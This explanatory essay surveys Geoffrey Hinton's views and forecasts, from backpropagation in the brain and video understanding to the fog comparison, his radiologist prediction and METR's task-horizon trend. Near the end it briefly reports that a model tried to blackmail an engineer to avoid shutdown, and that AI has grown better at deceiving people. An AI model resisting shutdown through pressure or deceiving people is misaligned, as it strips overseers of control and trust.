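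In 2016, Lillicrap, Cownden and colleagues found in *Random synaptic feedback weights support error backpropagation for deep learning* that the return weights do not have to match the forward weights. They sent the errors back through fixed random weights, and the network still learned because its forward weights gradually came into line with the random ones. This removed the best-known objection for small networks but not for large ones. In 2018, Bartunov, Santoro and colleagues, including Hinton, tested variants of this method and of another proposed for the brain in *Assessing the Scalability of Biologically-Motivated Deep Learning Algorithms and Architectures*. Many did well on handwritten digits, but they did significantly worse than backpropagation on photographs.

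Hinton, Timothy Lillicrap and three colleagues nevertheless made a fuller case for the idea in a 2020 review. They accepted that the cortex could hardly send back the error signals that strict backpropagation requires. They argued that its feedback connections might instead alter neurons' activity, and that the difference between the altered and original activity could serve as a local estimate of the error. This generalizes the proposal in Hinton's slides.

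Others found more ways a brain might do it. Pieter Roelfsema, a neuroscientist in Amsterdam, told Quanta Magazine that his network took only two to three times as long as backpropagation. It combined a signal from attention, which marks the neurons responsible for an action, with a general reward signal like the one dopamine provides. But according to the article, there was still no concrete evidence that living brains use any of these mechanisms. Daniel Yamins and his colleagues at Stanford suggested a way to look for it. They trained 1,056 artificial networks with different learning rules and could identify the rule from the activity of some of the neurons over time. The same might be possible with recordings from monkeys.

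In April 2026, Max, Jaras and colleagues presented a model of several areas of the cortex in *'Backpropagation and the brain' realized in cortical error neuron microcircuits*. Some of the model's pyramidal cells, the most common neurons in the cortex, represent things, and others represent errors. The model carries out backpropagation and takes account of recent physiological findings. The "small chance" of 2014 has grown somewhat, mainly because such models weaken the claim that backpropagation is impossible in a brain. Whether any brain uses it is still unknown.

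Hinton kept looking for alternatives to backpropagation. His 2022 paper *The Forward-Forward Algorithm* does without the backward pass, as its title suggests. A few months later, he came to think that the brain's learning method might be worse than backpropagation.

### The change of mind in 2023

For most of his career, Hinton had treated the brain as the best available guide. When Clark asked him in *Adapting ideas from neuroscience for AI* why AI designers should look at the brain, he answered that "it's the thing that works". The same conviction led him to capsules, which resemble columns of cortical cells.

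Hinton publicly gave up this belief on 7 October 2023, in a panel discussion recorded by the Center for Brains, Minds and Machines at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (CBMM, 2023). He said that for 50 years he had thought making AI a bit more like the brain would make it work a bit better, but "I no longer really believe that". That spring he had been thinking about computers that would use less energy by working in a more brain-like, analogue way. He realised that digital networks trained with backpropagation might be the better form of intelligence, though they need too much energy to have evolved.

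One reason was that digital networks can share what they learn. Thousands of identical copies can train on different data, average the resulting weight changes, and all apply that average. Hinton told Mitchell that a model with a trillion weights shares on the order of a trillion bits each time it does this, while a person conveys perhaps 100 bits in a sentence. Brains cannot share weights this way because each brain is wired differently, so the strength of a connection in one would be useless to another.

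His other reason was how much knowledge the models held for their size. In an interview with Scott Pelley, excerpted on the website Digital Scholarship, he said that the biggest chatbots had only about a trillion connections, while the human brain has about 100 trillion, yet the chatbots held far more knowledge than any person. He thought this suggested that they had "a much better way of getting knowledge into those connections".

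The comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, because a weight in a program and a synapse are not necessarily equivalent, and the chatbot was trained on perhaps a thousand times as many words as a person reads. Hinton's slides contain another explanation. For a brain, synapses are "much cheaper than training cases", so it makes sense to use a great many connections to get the most out of limited experience. A chatbot has the opposite problem of fitting an enormous amount of text into relatively few weights, so each may be good at what its circumstances require.

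Hinton also told the panel that language models had undermined the usual argument for the brain's superiority, that it needs less data. People had been comparing how well a student at the institute, who already knows a great deal, and an untrained network could learn from a few examples. The difference is much smaller when the student is compared with a trained language model, which can also pick up a new task from a few examples. This correction is fair, but it covers only the final step of learning a new task, since the model needed a trillion examples to reach that point and the student needed far fewer.

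Pietro Perona, who studies computer vision and computational neuroscience at Caltech, objected on the same panel that some knowledge has to come from having a body. He said that correlations are enough to predict what will happen, but changing the world requires knowing what causes what, which takes experiments. He added that no machine came close to even "a lousy biologist" at designing one. That comparison, made in 2023, has dated quickly. His distinction between predicting and intervening has held up better, although text contains many reports of other people's experiments. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said that he too would once have expected machines to need bodies or simulated worlds to learn abstract concepts, but "it just turns out, there is this other way to do it". He thought the models got some contact with the world through the people who rated their answers.

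Language models have also moved away from the brain in their depth. A neuron takes several milliseconds to respond, and people recognise an object in a few tenths of a second, which leaves time for perhaps 100 steps in a row. Hinton told Mitchell that current language models have many more layers than his family-tree network, and that these layers help them work out ambiguous words from the context. Models that write out their reasoning take far more steps, because each word they write becomes part of the input for the next pass through all the layers. A model with 100 layers that writes 1,000 words of reasoning goes through 100,000 layers in sequence. But people also take many steps to do a long calculation on paper, so the contrast applies only to quick perception.

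Hinton still took some ideas from the brain. He reminded the panel that dropout, a technique that switches off random units during training, came from thinking about neurons that fail to spike. He also named one idea that AI had yet to adopt, "fast weights", which change quickly and serve as a temporary memory. He had first built a network with them in 1973. Fast weights do not suit current hardware, which is efficient because it processes many examples with the same weights. Ilya Sutskever, his former student and by then chief scientist of OpenAI, thought there might be one to three more big ideas to borrow from the brain. Sutskever also saw growing evidence that networks and brains represent images and language in similar ways, which would make AI more useful to neuroscience than Hinton now expected.

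### Ideas or computing power

In the AMA, Hinton declined to choose between big new ideas and computing power. Either was easy to defend at the time, since AlexNet had needed new ideas, fast graphics processors and an unusually large set of labelled photographs. KDnuggets also lists diminishing returns from large-scale data mining among the topics he discussed, though it does not quote him on it.

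Looking back, Hinton gives scale more of the credit. He told Mitchell that in the 1980s he and his colleagues thought backpropagation had solved everything, "and little did we know we had". They lacked data and computing power, and for many years did not realise that this was the main problem. Ideas still mattered, and Hinton mentioned better types of artificial neuron, better ways to stop networks from memorising their training data, and transformers, which made training large language models efficient. He had once hoped to replace backpropagation, but these ideas left it in place and helped networks make use of scale.

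The supply of text is limited, however. Hassabis compared the internet to the coal and oil that fuelled the Industrial Revolution, which people found rather than made. At a conference in New York in May 2026, Hinton described how models might keep improving without much more text (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The 'godfather of AI' says we're not just creating new beings*). He argued that a model can reason from some of its beliefs to a conclusion that contradicts another belief. The contradiction shows that something is wrong, and the model can learn from it without new data. Hinton concluded that language models "can get hugely smarter without a lot more data", and said that Hassabis agreed.

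He cited as a precedent AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, which started by imitating expert moves and became far stronger once it generated its own games. He also pointed to an AI that had just proved one of Paul Erdős's conjectures using a branch of mathematics that nobody had thought to apply. A contradiction shows that at least one belief is false but not which one. Go and mathematics are the easiest cases for the argument because the result of a game or a proof settles which one it is. If a model has contradictory beliefs about a disease, more reasoning may show which is less plausible, but at some point somebody has to examine patients.

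Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of Hinton, published a rebuttal a few days later. He was mainly attacking Hinton's claim that AI companies are creating a new kind of being, but part of his case applies here. In Lichtenberg's summary, Marcus argued that a person builds a mental model through lived experience, whereas a language model memorises the internet. Memorising cannot explain how a model could produce a new proof, but the objection has more force outside mathematics, where a model's beliefs can be consistent with each other and still be false.

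## Five-year expectations and the comparison with fog

Hinton put no date on most of what he said about the future in the AMA, but he did give a timeframe for video. According to KDnuggets, he thought the most exciting areas of the next five years, which ended in November 2019, would be "really understanding videos and text". He would be disappointed if by then nothing could watch a YouTube video and tell the story of what happened.

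### Telling the story of a video

In a 2015 talk excerpted in On the Media's *Geoffrey Hinton on How Neural Networks Revolutionized AI*, the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li said that the most advanced machines still struggled to describe a single picture, which a three-year-old can do.

By late 2019 programs could describe short clips. *VideoBERT* (Sun, Myers and colleagues, 2019) presented a Google system, trained on about 300,000 YouTube cooking videos, that could write a recipe-style sentence describing what a cook was doing. In the captioning test, however, people had already marked where each step began and ended. The system wrote a separate sentence for each step and did not tell a story, so Hinton had reason to be disappointed.

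The video understanding Hinton had hoped for within five years took a little over nine. In February 2024, Google reported in *Our next-generation model* that Gemini 1.5 could follow the plot of a 44-minute silent film by Buster Keaton. Because the film was silent, the model could not get the story from the soundtrack, as a program can often do for much of an ordinary YouTube video. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) raised the limit on video length to about three hours, and by 2026 anyone could give a chatbot a link to a YouTube video and ask what happened in it. Hinton's forecast for text was more accurate, as networks could already write passable paragraphs on many subjects by late 2019.

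### Real reasoning

Hinton said only that reasoning would come "in the not too distant future". He said this because the Neural Turing Machine had learned to sort. The machine's separate memory did not catch on, but transformers also read information by taking a weighted average.

Four years later, Hinton was more cautious. He told Martin Ford, in *Architects of Intelligence* (2018), that reasoning would come late and that it would be "quite a long time" before big networks were as good at it as people. This is consistent with his earlier remark, since a program can reason a little long before it reasons as well as a person. But the 2014 forecast proved more accurate than the 2018 one. When ChatGPT solved his brain teasers, Hinton called this "way more reasoning than we thought these things could do", according to Toronto Life's *Rage Against the Machine*. In December 2025 he said that AI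 had progressed even faster than he had expected, particularly in reasoning and in deceiving people (Ma 2025, *‘Godfather of AI’ Geoffrey Hinton predicts 2026 will see the technology get*).

Some researchers doubted that AI models were reasoning at all. Earlier in 2025, a team at Apple had given reasoning models a series of increasingly difficult logic puzzles. The models failed on the hardest ones, and the team concluded that the models had hit a limit. The journalist Nicholas Thompson raised this result with Hinton in July 2025, in a conversation transcribed in Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2025). Hinton replied that some people solve an easy problem, take longer over a harder one and give up on the hardest almost at once. He said nobody would conclude that these people cannot reason, only that they are not very good at it.

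That is a good answer to the claim that the models do not reason. Thompson then asked whether systems that give up might never solve the really hard problems, and Hinton could say only that it depended on how smart they got. AI soon helped to solve one such problem in mathematics, the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859 and was proved in November 2026.

### Questions about pictures

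In the Turing test, a judge exchanges written messages with a person and a machine, and the machine passes if the judge cannot tell which is which. Hinton thought that answering questions about pictures would be a better test. He gave the example of Eliza, a 1960s program that imitated a psychotherapist, mostly by turning the user's words into questions. Such programs fool people, he said, "because we project meaning into their answers". It is harder to fool people this way when the questions are about a picture, because a question such as how many dogs it shows needs a specific answer.

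Programs could also answer many of these questions correctly without using the pictures. *Making the V in VQA Matter* (Goyal, Khot and colleagues, 2017) examined a widely used collection of questions about pictures. "Tennis" was the right answer to 41% of the questions that began "What sport is", and "2" was right for 39% of those that began "How many". For questions that began "Do you see a", a program that always answered "yes" would be right 87% of the time. Goyal and colleagues responded by pairing each question with two similar pictures for which the right answers differed. Hinton's test is a good one if someone designs it with similar care.

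He later relied on a different, text-only test. In a 2026 interview quoted in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on AI safety*, he said that his criterion for real understanding had always been whether a system could explain why a joke is funny. Google's chatbots could do this before OpenAI's, and seeing it was one of the two things that made him realise how dangerous AI was. His own 2014 objection applies to this test too, since the training data may contain explanations of well-known jokes, so a newly invented joke is a better test.

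Hinton had not expected machines to do well at conversation so soon. In 2018, Ford asked him when a machine might pass a two-hour Turing test. He said it would probably take 10 to 100 years, with a very small chance of it happening before the end of the next decade. Toronto Life reports that, after trying ChatGPT, he thought machines were passing the Turing test for the first time, though his trial was presumably shorter than two hours.

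### Whether language models understand

In a late 2024 talk transcribed in Valence's *AI Unpacked with Nobel Laureate Geoffrey Hinton*, Hinton said of large language models that "they really do understand, and they understand in the same way as we do". This is consistent with his earlier warning about Eliza, which concerned programs that manipulate strings of symbols. Language models take in and put out symbols, but the processing in between, he told Ford, is "nothing like strings of symbols, it's big vectors of neural activity".

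His most interesting argument is that a model has to find analogies, because it can fit everything it knows into its connections only if facts with the same underlying structure share some of them. Hinton once asked GPT-4, before it had access to the web, why a compost heap is like an atom bomb. It answered that the scales of time and energy are very different but that both involve a chain reaction. A hotter heap produces heat faster, just as a bomb with more neutrons produces neutrons faster. Hinton thought the model had probably found the analogy during training rather than when he asked. It could also have read the comparison somewhere, and the example does not show which happened.

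He also accuses his opponents of a double standard. In the 2024 University of Edinburgh interview, he recalled that AI researchers in the 1970s thought a program understood English if it could follow an instruction to put a certain block in the blue box. When a neural network does much more, critics say it is only using statistical correlations, "as if statistical correlations aren't understanding". He further argues that nobody has a better model of how people understand sentences, but this argument is weaker because the best available model can still be wrong.

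In 2026 he said more simply that "you can't answer a question unless you understand the question" (CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on AI forecasting*). That is too strong, because the program that always says "yes" answers 87% of one kind of question correctly without understanding any of them. The argument works only for new questions whose answers are hard to guess.

The writer Ted Chiang has a reply that sounds much like Hinton in 2014. Big Technology's *Nobel Prize Winner Geoffrey Hinton on AI*, an article by the journalist Alex Kantrowitz, quotes Chiang's comparison of belief in a conscious language model to belief in a very convincing deepfake. Chiang argues that nothing in a faked video makes it good evidence, because one also has to know where the video came from. He was writing about consciousness, which Hinton also attributes to current models. His objection is strong there, because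 a model trained on what conscious people wrote would probably sound conscious whether it was or not. The objection is weaker against claims that models understand, because understanding has results that other people can check, such as whether a proof is valid.

Yann LeCun, who co-wrote the *Nature* review with Hinton, has a more practical objection. As Thompson summarised it, current models learn mostly from text, have no model of the world and cannot plan. Hinton answered that the models were improving in all these respects. They disagree here mainly about how far the present approach will go.

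### A future that reviewers would reject

Hinton guessed in the AMA that the long-term future of machine learning would be something most researchers considered "utterly ridiculous" and would reject as a paper for NIPS, the field's main conference. He had seen widely dismissed ideas gain acceptance before. In the Nobel Prize's *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton*, he compared the history of neural networks to continental drift, which nearly all geologists had dismissed as rubbish when he was a boy.

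NIPS had already accepted a forerunner of the large language model, the translation paper by Sutskever, Vinyals and Le, which appeared there in December 2014. Reviewers accepted its method, but they would have doubted a claim that a much larger network of this general kind would one day answer obscure questions about British tax law better than 99% of the population. Hinton told Valence that even enthusiasts would not have believed this in 2010. He added that if people had said in the 1980s that their networks would work when they were a million times bigger, it would have sounded like "a pathetic excuse".

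The guess was right about the results and mostly wrong about the method. It was also very safe, since Hinton gave no date and did not say what the ridiculous thing would be. He told the Nobel interviewer that most ideas that contradict what everyone else believes turn out to be wrong.

### Fog and tail lights

Hinton uses the fog comparison to explain why he avoids long-range forecasts, most fully in his talk for Valence. Someone driving at night on an unfamiliar road may follow the tail lights of the car in front. In clear air, their brightness falls with the square of the distance, so at three times the distance they are nine times dimmer. Fog removes a fixed fraction of the remaining light for every unit of distance. The table shows the two effects separately, with the brightness at distance 1 as 100% and a fog that halves the light per unit.

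| Distance | Fog | Clear air |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 50% | 25% |
| 5 | 6% | 4% |
| 10 | 0.2% | 1% |
| 20 | 0.0002% | 0.25% |

Up to a distance of six units, more light gets through the fog than would remain under the inverse-square law. Beyond that, less gets through, and soon almost none. A good view of the near future is therefore no reason to expect even a poor view of the distant future. Hinton exaggerates a little when he says that you can see clearly at 100 yards and nothing at 200. That would be true only in a thick fog, since a fog that lets half the light through the first 100 yards still lets a quarter through 200.

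The comparison applies to AI because small errors in an estimated growth rate compound. Suppose two forecasters agree on what AI can do today, but one thinks its abilities double every six months and the other every eight. Their predictions for the following year are fairly close, at growth factors of 4 and 2.8. For ten years ahead, they predict factors of about a million and 33,000.

Hinton held much the same view before he is known to have used the comparison with fog. In 2016 he told Maclean's, for *The meaning of AlphaGo, the AI program that beat a Go champ*, that he refused to say anything about what lay more than five years ahead. By June 2026 he had shortened that distance, saying on Kantrowitz's podcast (at 7:34 in the video) that one can see clearly for "a few years, maybe one or two years", and then not at all. A longer quotation in Mind Revolution's *Geoffrey Hinton's Warning*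 shows that he was talking about things that grow exponentially, and said only that AI "may be" one of them.

### Hinton's own forecasts

If Hinton is right about fog, his short-range forecasts should be much better than his long-range ones. Yet his best-known short-range forecast was wrong. In 2016 he said it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, though he added, "It might be 10 years". He also suggested that hospitals stop training radiologists. Eight years later, a young physician reported in The New Republic that the shortage of radiologists was the largest in history, and knew people who had chosen other careers because of such predictions. By 2025 the average American radiologist earned $571,000 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*).

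Hinton told Valence that he had been off by a factor of two, possibly three. In July 2025 he told Thompson the factor was about three, and said he had underestimated how conservative medicine is. A factor of three would move his five-year forecast to 2031. But he also told Valence that it might take another ten years before AI read almost all scans and doctors checked the results. That would be 2034, 18 years after he made the forecast.

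In a *New York Times* interview cited in AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*, Hinton also said that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only image analysis, and was wrong about the timing but not the direction. This defence is partly fair. In the forum thread *Does anyone know of any AI-related predictions by Hinton?*, one commenter thought he was mostly right about the technology and completely wrong about its effect on society, and another pointed out that radiologists also perform image-guided procedures. But Hinton had given advice about the profession, which is where he was most wrong. Even his more generous limit of ten years expired in November 2026.

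At least one of Hinton's short-range forecasts was right. In the Maclean's interview he expected neural networks to take over machine translation soon, and by 2018 he could tell Ford that Google translated this way. His forecast about radiologists also covered only the next few years, but their future depends on hospitals, laws and their other duties as well as on how well a program performs.

His longer forecasts were wrong in the opposite direction. For most of his career he thought AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away. He gave up that estimate around the time he left Google in 2023. In an interview carried by Technology Times, he said 5 to 20 years, though he didn't rule out one or two years, or 100. In December 2024 he told the Nobel interviewer there was a 50% chance of it within 5 to 20 years, then remembered that he had guessed the same a year earlier and changed it to "between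 four and 19 years". In July 2025 he worried that the inventor Ray Kurzweil might be right about 2029. By mid-2026 Hinton, then 78, expected it in his own lifetime, according to TechNews' *AI 是新實體還是預測工具？* (2026).

Hinton's 2026 remarks can be checked soonest in mathematics. According to Mind Revolution's account of the June interview, AI's success with some of Paul Erdős's conjectures suggests that it could go on to invent whole new systems of numbers. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis came within six months. In early December, Google DeepMind announced a proof of one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture, a set of predictions in number theory from the 1980s (Radar Digital, 2026, *DeepMind says it has proven a case of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture*). Settling old conjectures differs from inventing new kinds of mathematics, so the idea that AI could do the latter remains untested. But AI mathematics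 advanced fast enough to make Hinton's two-year limit look sensible.

### The case for extrapolation

An obvious objection to the fog comparison is that some trends are easy to extrapolate. If a quantity has doubled at regular intervals for years, one can extend the line a little further, as Hinton does himself. In the interview that Ma reports, he said that the length of the tasks AI can complete doubles about every seven months, and that in a few years AI would do software projects that now take a month.

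METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures this with a "time horizon", the time a skilled person needs for tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that the horizon had been about an hour in March 2025 and that public models now reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks. A forecaster who had started with one hour and assumed a doubling every seven months would have predicted about seven hours. That forecaster would have correctly expected a large increase but underestimated the new horizon by a factor of nearly four, though the comparison is rough because the tasks have changed.

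METR now puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months. If a month's work is about 167 hours, the seven-month trend would have reached it in mid-2029, and the new one would reach it in the autumn of 2027. Such a forecast is better than nothing, but it moved by almost two years within one year, which is a fair illustration of Hinton's point.

The trend may not last, either. Stan reports in *The window for action may close* (2026) that Hinton and scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic, among others, have warned of an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, making progress self-reinforcing. Extrapolating from earlier measurements would not show when that starts. In an October 2026 interview summarised in Huxiu's *Hinton最新访谈* (2026), Hinton thought there might be only a year or two left to prepare regulation and safety testing, which is about as far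 ahead as he now claims to be able to predict.

Even an accurate trend does not show what the systems will be like. In 2016 Hinton told Maclean's that AI would not reach human-level abilities until networks had as many adjustable connections as the brain. He put the brain at 1,000 trillion and the largest networks at about a billion, so networks would have had to double in size about 20 times. Someone could have predicted the growth of networks perfectly and still have been badly misled about their abilities, because models with a small fraction of the brain's connections turned out to know more than any person. No one could have predicted from a graph of network sizes, either, that a model would try to blackmail an engineer to avoid being switched off, the behaviour that Hinton told Thompson worried him most.

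In December 2025 Hinton also went beyond the trend when he said that software projects would need very few people once AI could do a month's work. He may be right, but he was inferring what will happen to a profession from what a program can do, as he did with radiologists in 2016.
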